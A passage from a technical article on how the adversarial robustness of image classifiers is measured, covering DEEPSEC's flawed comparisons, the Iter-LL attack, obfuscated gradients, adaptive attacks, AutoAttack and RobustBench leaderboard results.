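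DEEPSEC's perturbation budgets were also a problem. It tested CIFAR-10 at 0.1 and 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, about three and six times the usual 8/255, and went as high as 0.6 in one experiment. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey. In the experiment that went up to 0.6, an attacker on MNIST did worse at 0.6 than at 0.2, although a working attack should never do worse with a larger budget.

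### How Step-LL came to look stronger than Iter-LL

DEEPSEC's results seem to show that the one-step attack, Step-LL, beats the iterative one, Iter-LL. Against a CIFAR-10 network with PGD training, the published success rate was 39% for Step-LL and 16.3% for Iter-LL. In the draft, Carlini points out that Step-LL also did better on all but one of the other defended networks, often by more than 20 percentage points.

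The two percentages have different denominators. DEEPSEC kept only those altered images that had succeeded against the undefended network.

| | Step-LL | Iter-LL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes on the undefended network | 134 | 1,000 |
| Images tried on the defended network | 134 | 1,000 |
| Images that fooled the defended network | About 52 | 163 |
| Published success rate | 39% | 16.3% |

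Counting images reverses the order, since Iter-LL is known to have fooled the defended network 163 times and Step-LL about 52 times. But this comparison isn't fair either, because DEEPSEC never tried the other 866 Step-LL images on the defended network. Step-LL's success rate over all 1,000 images could have been anywhere from 5.2%, if none of those 866 had fooled the network, to 91.8%, if all of them had, so the published data can't show which attack was better.

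The filter probably favoured Step-LL. The 134 images it kept were those on which this crude attack had worked unusually well, perhaps because the photographs were close to a boundary between classes. Iter-LL succeeded every time, so its 1,000 images included the difficult ones.

DEEPSEC could have made a fairer comparison without creating new images by comparing the two attacks only on the 134 photographs where Step-LL had succeeded, since Iter-LL had succeeded on all 1,000. Testing all 1,000 images from each attack would have been better still. Step-LL might have done better in either test, because one-step perturbations often transfer better, but that would not make it the stronger attack when the attacker can compute the defended network's gradients. To find out which attack is stronger in that case, DEEPSEC would have had to run both on the defended network itself.

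### The DEEPSEC authors' reply

Carlini also raised the problems publicly on DEEPSEC's code page, where *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019) listed three departures from Madry and colleagues' method. DEEPSEC mixed clean images into the training loss, used a much smaller network, and trained for 20 passes through the data, compared with 83 in the original on MNIST. These changes may explain why DEEPSEC found PGD training less effective than a simpler form of adversarial training.

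In reply, the DEEPSEC team admitted that it had "carelessly mixed" clean and altered images and promised a correction. It argued that the mistake shouldn't weaken the defence, since a clean image also lies within the perturbation budget. Madry disagreed, citing experiments in which mixing made networks less robust. Xie and Yuille's later ImageNet results support Madry, though their networks used batch normalisation, which made the loss of robustness much worse.

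The DEEPSEC team defended the smaller network and shorter training as fair because every defence had used the same network and training settings. They had a point, since if one defence gets a larger network, a better score may come from the size alone. But Madry and colleagues had presented the need for a larger network as one of their main findings, so the shared setting handicapped their method in particular. The DEEPSEC team itself made the sensible suggestion of repeating the comparison with a larger network for every defence that involves retraining.

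The *DEEPSEC* code last changed on 21 May 2019, about three months after Carlini's posts, and 15 issues remained open, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Correcting the training loss would have repaired only one of the defences. The Iter-LL scores in the published tables would still come from images made on undefended networks, and Carlini advised readers to use those tables only as measurements of transfer.

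## What a good score shows, and the tests used now

The accuracy that a network keeps under Iter-LL is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Robust accuracy counts an image only if the network labels it correctly under every perturbation within the budget, whereas an attack tries only a few of them. For any attack $a$ that respects the budget and any set of $N$ test images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|X'-X_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left[f(X')=y_i\right]\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(a(X_i))=y_i\right].$$

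The bracket is 1 if the classifier $f$ gives the right label and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is robust accuracy, and the right side is the score a paper reports.

A low score therefore proves that a defence is weak. The adversarially trained network from 2016 had 1.5% accuracy under Iter-LL at a budget of 16, so its robust accuracy on those images is at most 1.5%, however well it does against other attacks. If a network scores 89%, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 89%.

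A stronger attack lowers the bound without any change in the network. In the tutorial for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, one network classifies 29 of 50 images correctly (58%) under ordinary PGD and 27 (54%) under a stronger version.

A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. One network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has both bounds. Its developers can prove 32.24% robust accuracy, and its accuracy under the strongest listed attack is 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But the network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), who introduced the leaderboard in *RobustBench*, say that for most networks the provable figure is far too low to be useful. Testers cannot compute robust accuracy exactly for networks of realistic size, so they mostly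 try to lower the upper bound.

### Average and worst case

Testers usually run several attacks, and how they combine the results can change the conclusion. In this made-up example, a network labels five clean images correctly, and testers then run three attacks against it.

| Image | Iter-LL | BIM | PGD | Right under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
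| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The network's average accuracy over the three attacks is 67%, and its lowest accuracy under any single attack is 60%. But an attacker who has all three can run each of them and submit whichever image fools the network, which lowers its accuracy to 20%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends this last figure, which takes the best attack for each image and then averages over the images. It can never exceed the other two figures, but it is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

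Weak attacks inflate the average, as they did in DEEPSEC and the 2017 competition. Adding a fourth attack that left every image unchanged would raise the average from 67% to 75%, but the per-image figure would stay at 20%. The competition's worst-case score was an entry's lowest accuracy under any single attack. This was 53.6% for the best entry, so its per-image figure would have been 53.6% or less.

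### Why Iter-LL can miss adversarial examples

Because Iter-LL aims for a distant class, it can fail on an image where an attack aimed at a nearer class would succeed. An untargeted attack avoids this problem, as does a targeted attack that tries several classes in turn. Trying several classes also sends the search in different directions, which helps when the gradient is a poor guide in one of them.

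The attack may also stop too early. Kurakin and colleagues' rule gives ten steps at a budget of 8, now standard for CIFAR-10, and five at a budget of 4, now standard for ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

Researchers disagree about whether a defence deserves credit for slowing an attack down. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) consider a network whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after ten. Athalye and colleagues argue, in effect, that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness. They are right about robust accuracy, because its definition puts no limit on the attacker's computation. The number of iterations measures how much computation the attack needs, which is a separate quantity.

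A fixed step size can keep the attack from settling on the best image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, address this with APGD, short for Auto-PGD, which works as follows:

1. Begin with steps of twice the budget, and add a quarter of the previous move to each new one.
2. Keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
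3. At set checkpoints, halve the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step was not halved there.
4. After halving, continue from the best image.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack explores the whole permitted region with large steps early on, then refines the result with smaller ones. In the two-pixel example, halving the step would have let the first pixel reach its best value, 0.5.

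Random restarts, which Iter-LL lacks, give an attack more chances to succeed. If each random start had an independent 50% chance of fooling the classifier on an image, all ten of ten starts would fail about once in a thousand times. Real starts are not independent, because a defence that makes the gradient misleading at one starting point may do so at most of the others too.

### What the loss function rewards

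Very large logits can make the gradient of an untargeted attack's cross-entropy loss round to zero, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein found the same problem in another defence on CIFAR-10. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and PGD hardly worked until they divided the logits by a constant.

Iter-LL mostly avoids this failure because its gradient with respect to the logits stays large on a confident network if the code computes the loss directly from the logits. An early implementation that computes the probabilities first can still round the target class's probability to zero and lose the gradient.

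Cross-entropy causes a different problem for Iter-LL. In the two-pixel example with a budget of 0.55, it made the attack undo an error it had already produced. C's probability there is highest when the first pixel has moved by 0.5 and the second by 0.55, which leaves A and B tied at 0.95. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore stop on the boundary between A and B, although some changes within the budget do cause errors.

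A loss that compares only the target with the true class does better here. The difference $Z_C - Z_A$ equals $d_1 + 2d_2 - 2$, so an attack that raises it moves both pixels by the full 0.55. B then has the highest score. B is not the target, but a test of robust accuracy counts any wrong label as an error.

Croce and Hein use the same comparison in their targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which the attack maximises:

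$$\text{DLR}_t = -\frac{Z_y - Z_t}{Z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Z_{\pi_3} + Z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $t$ the target, and $\pi_1$, $\pi_3$ and $\pi_4$ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same.

In their tests on 43 defended models, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Under the fixed-step version of PGD that was generally strongest, the models' mean accuracy was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the untargeted DLR loss. APGD, which adapts its step size, lowered those figures to 54.0% and 48.5%.

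### Obfuscated gradients

All these improvements follow the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient useless can defeat them all. Athalye and colleagues looked for such defences among nine accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that a defence's design makes inevitable. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, staying within each paper's own perturbation budget.

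They describe three forms of the problem, each with a general remedy:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation such as rounding, which has no useful slope. The tester runs the real operation on the forward pass and puts a smooth approximation in its place on the backward pass. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
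- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence makes random choices. The tester computes the gradient for many random draws and follows the average.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence repeats a computation many times before it classifies the image. The tester describes the image with a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the repeated steps.

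When the defence is a preprocessing step $g$ that changes the image only slightly, the simplest BPDA approximation treats it as if it did nothing:

$$\nabla_X J(f(g(X)), y) \;\approx\; \nabla_{X'} J(f(X'), y)\Big|_{X' = g(X)}$$

The attacker applies $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original image. Each step is less accurate, so the attack may need more steps. Iter-LL could use any of these remedies, since they change only the gradient calculation.

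A tester can often spot the problem without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

One of the seven papers had such a sign in its own results. The developers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on images transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues used an approximation of the gradient to reduce the accuracy to 30%, lower than that of ordinary adversarial training without the new defence.

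Cascade adversarial training, the method of Na and colleagues, was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed robustness because Na and colleagues had already reported a low figure. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.015 (about 4/255), the network kept roughly 16% accuracy, compared with more than 70% for Madry and colleagues' PGD training. Athalye and colleagues credit Na and colleagues with running a strong optimisation-based attack themselves.

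### Adaptive attacks

By 2020, most researchers had accepted that they should test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that such tests were almost absent from defence papers in 2017, but appeared in about a third of them in 2018 and in nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recently published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

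The researchers picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. It shows that an adaptive test by a defence's own developers is weak evidence that the defence works, since almost all thirteen papers had included one. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other had not answered the first message.

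The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit the new defence. Several of the study's lessons apply to any evaluation:

- Attack the complete system, including any preprocessing, and identify the part that its robustness depends on.
- Choose a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. If it lacks this property, even a perfect optimiser may fail.
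- Try more than one way of optimising the loss, including methods that don't use gradients.
- When a defence includes adversarial training, train it on a strong attack. Several combined defences were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training had been too weak.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Iter-LL with its 2016 settings is not adaptive at all, because Kurakin and colleagues chose every setting before any of these defences existed.

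### AutoAttack

A fixed test can still be much better than the usual practice. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail in different ways, and the tester has no settings to choose.

| Component | How it searches | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss on the true label | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Raises one wrong class relative to the true one | 9 runs of 100 steps |
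| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that reaches one wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's output scores | 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, including the least likely one, but ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, so AutoAttack never targets the least likely class there.

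Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. If it succeeds on many images where the other three attacks failed, the tester has good reason to suspect masking.

The attacks run in sequence, each on only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The final score is therefore the worst case for each image over all four. An image that none of them breaks requires 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, while one that the first attack breaks requires at most 100 steps.

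Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it gave a lower accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and the current records

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as a standard test for comparing defences. On its L-infinity leaderboards, attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and by at most 4/255 for ImageNet. The attacks are untargeted in the sense that any wrong label counts as a success.

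Croce and colleagues accept only networks that a standard attack can test fairly. The network must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the image, give the same output for the same input, and classify an image without running an optimisation loop. These rules exclude the designs that most often produce obfuscated gradients. They may also exclude a good defence, and the organisers say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded designs.

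The software also warns users when AutoAttack's accuracy figure may be too high. One warning sign is that Square Attack does much better than the gradient-based attacks. This happened with a network that kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once helped reduce the figure to 7.4%.

Outsiders can also submit adaptive attacks, so the leaderboard lists a "best known" accuracy beside the AutoAttack score. The CIFAR figures below come from RobustBench as of April 2026 and from its CIFAR-100 list. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much robustness reduces ordinary accuracy.

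| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | Not given |

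MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. Under APGD with BPDA, however, both modified networks scored slightly below the originals. The leading ImageNet score is also an AutoAttack result for a MeanSparse network, so it may be a few points too high.

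The network ranked 16th on the CIFAR-10 list had a larger drop. Its accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% once testers added images transferred from the network it was based on.

The records still reflect real progress. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 2017 has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 30 points less than the current leader. At the bottom of the list, four defences have between 0% and 1.35%, and an ordinary network has 0%.

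Progress on the leaderboard has slowed or moved elsewhere. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024. He also compared 186 of its networks with ordinary ones and found a loss of accuracy on clean images, which a robust accuracy score alone doesn't show. On ImageNet, the robust networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture, and the leading robust network was 12.2 points behind the best ordinary classifier of any kind.

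### Recent challenges to the standard

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 question whether one attack suite at one budget is enough. Rankings change with the budget, as Dong and colleagues had already found in 2019, and Scionis and colleagues propose replacing the single score with the area under a network's whole accuracy curve. They divide it by the area for an imaginary best defence, which for each image has the largest resistance found in any network under comparison:

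$$\text{defence optimality} = \frac{\text{area under the network's curve}}{\text{area under the best-defence curve}}$$

A network that matched the best defence on every image would score 1. The ranking no longer depends on one chosen budget, but it depends on which networks are compared. It also gives weight to large budgets that some users may not care about.

Their second complaint is that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. Under the L-infinity norm, AutoAttack came close to the best result of any attack in their pool. Its optimality, a measure from AttackBench, ranged from 98.3% to 99.7% on 13 networks that they had not used to choose their own attacks. Their largest set of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13.

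To build that set, an algorithm divided 12,000 queries among the available attacks according to how much each one improved the result. Under the L-infinity norm, it gave 8,700 queries to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. The available targets were the nine most likely wrong classes, so on ImageNet the algorithm could not have chosen the least likely class, which is the class Iter-LL targets. Once a tester has good untargeted attacks, more starting points seem to help more than extra targets. This applies to networks that standard attacks can already test well, but several targets remain useful when the gradient is misleading.

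Other tests go beyond the L-infinity norm. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 networks are tested against several kinds of perturbation. Talluri worked alone and was testing his own software, so the exact figure needs confirmation, but a gap is unsurprising because most of these networks were trained against only one kind.

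Talluri also reviews two 2025 papers in which familiar errors reappear. One found that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. The other examined defences that use an image-generating model to remove adversarial noise. Their robustness collapsed once the testers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the defences' random choices.

Fenaux and colleagues raise the more basic objection that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most deployed systems, whose owners keep the weights secret. They therefore study transfer attacks instead. A leaderboard score, by contrast, estimates how accurate a model would remain under attack if the attacker had its weights.

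*Less is more* (2025) removes parts of AutoAttack to find which ones contribute most, with the aim of building a test that needs less computation.

### Whether to keep using Iter-LL

The best reason to keep Iter-LL is that it can reject a bad defence quickly. It takes ten steps per image at 8/255, and a score near zero is enough to reject the defence. It also avoids label leaking, and it still has a usable gradient when a network is so confident that untargeted cross-entropy has none.

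However, Iter-LL saves less computation over AutoAttack than it seems to. AutoAttack's first component takes 100 steps and fools a weak defence on most images, so the slower components run on only the few that remain. On a modern graphics processor, the difference between ten and 100 steps rarely matters for a few thousand images. BIM takes as much computation as Iter-LL, and Na and colleagues' results showed that it can be much stronger on networks with some adversarial training.

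Iter-LL is also useful for comparing new networks with results in older papers, especially papers that didn't release a model. To compare a new network with the 2016 results, a researcher has to run the same attack with the same budget, step size and number of steps. If the old weights are available, running a current attack on both networks is more informative.

The attack is harder to replace for its original purpose, producing severe errors on ImageNet. Like Kurakin and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues were concerned about confusions between similar dog breeds, so they used random targets on ImageNet. AutoAttack counts minor and severe errors equally, and its targeted attacks on ImageNet try only the most likely wrong classes. Two networks with the same robust accuracy could differ greatly in how easily an attacker can make them classify a dog as an airplane.

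Measuring that resistance requires the target-hit rate. A low hit rate has the same weakness as high accuracy, since a better attack might hit the target more often. The tester should therefore keep the least likely class as the target but replace the 2016 loop with APGD, a targeted DLR loss and several random starts. The result still covers only one severe error per image. If mistaking an image for certain classes would be dangerous in practice, it makes more sense to target those classes directly.

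There is a strong case for dropping Iter-LL as a test of general robustness. Untargeted attacks succeed more easily than targeted ones, so they are harder to defend against. Tramèr and colleagues note that this is why papers proposing defences normally test against untargeted attacks, since a network that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted one. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack already tries the least likely class, with more steps and a better loss than Iter-LL.

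A tester who still includes Iter-LL should count its successes in the per-image worst case, where they can only lower the defence's score. If the tester averaged over attacks instead, a weak result from Iter-LL would make the defence look better.
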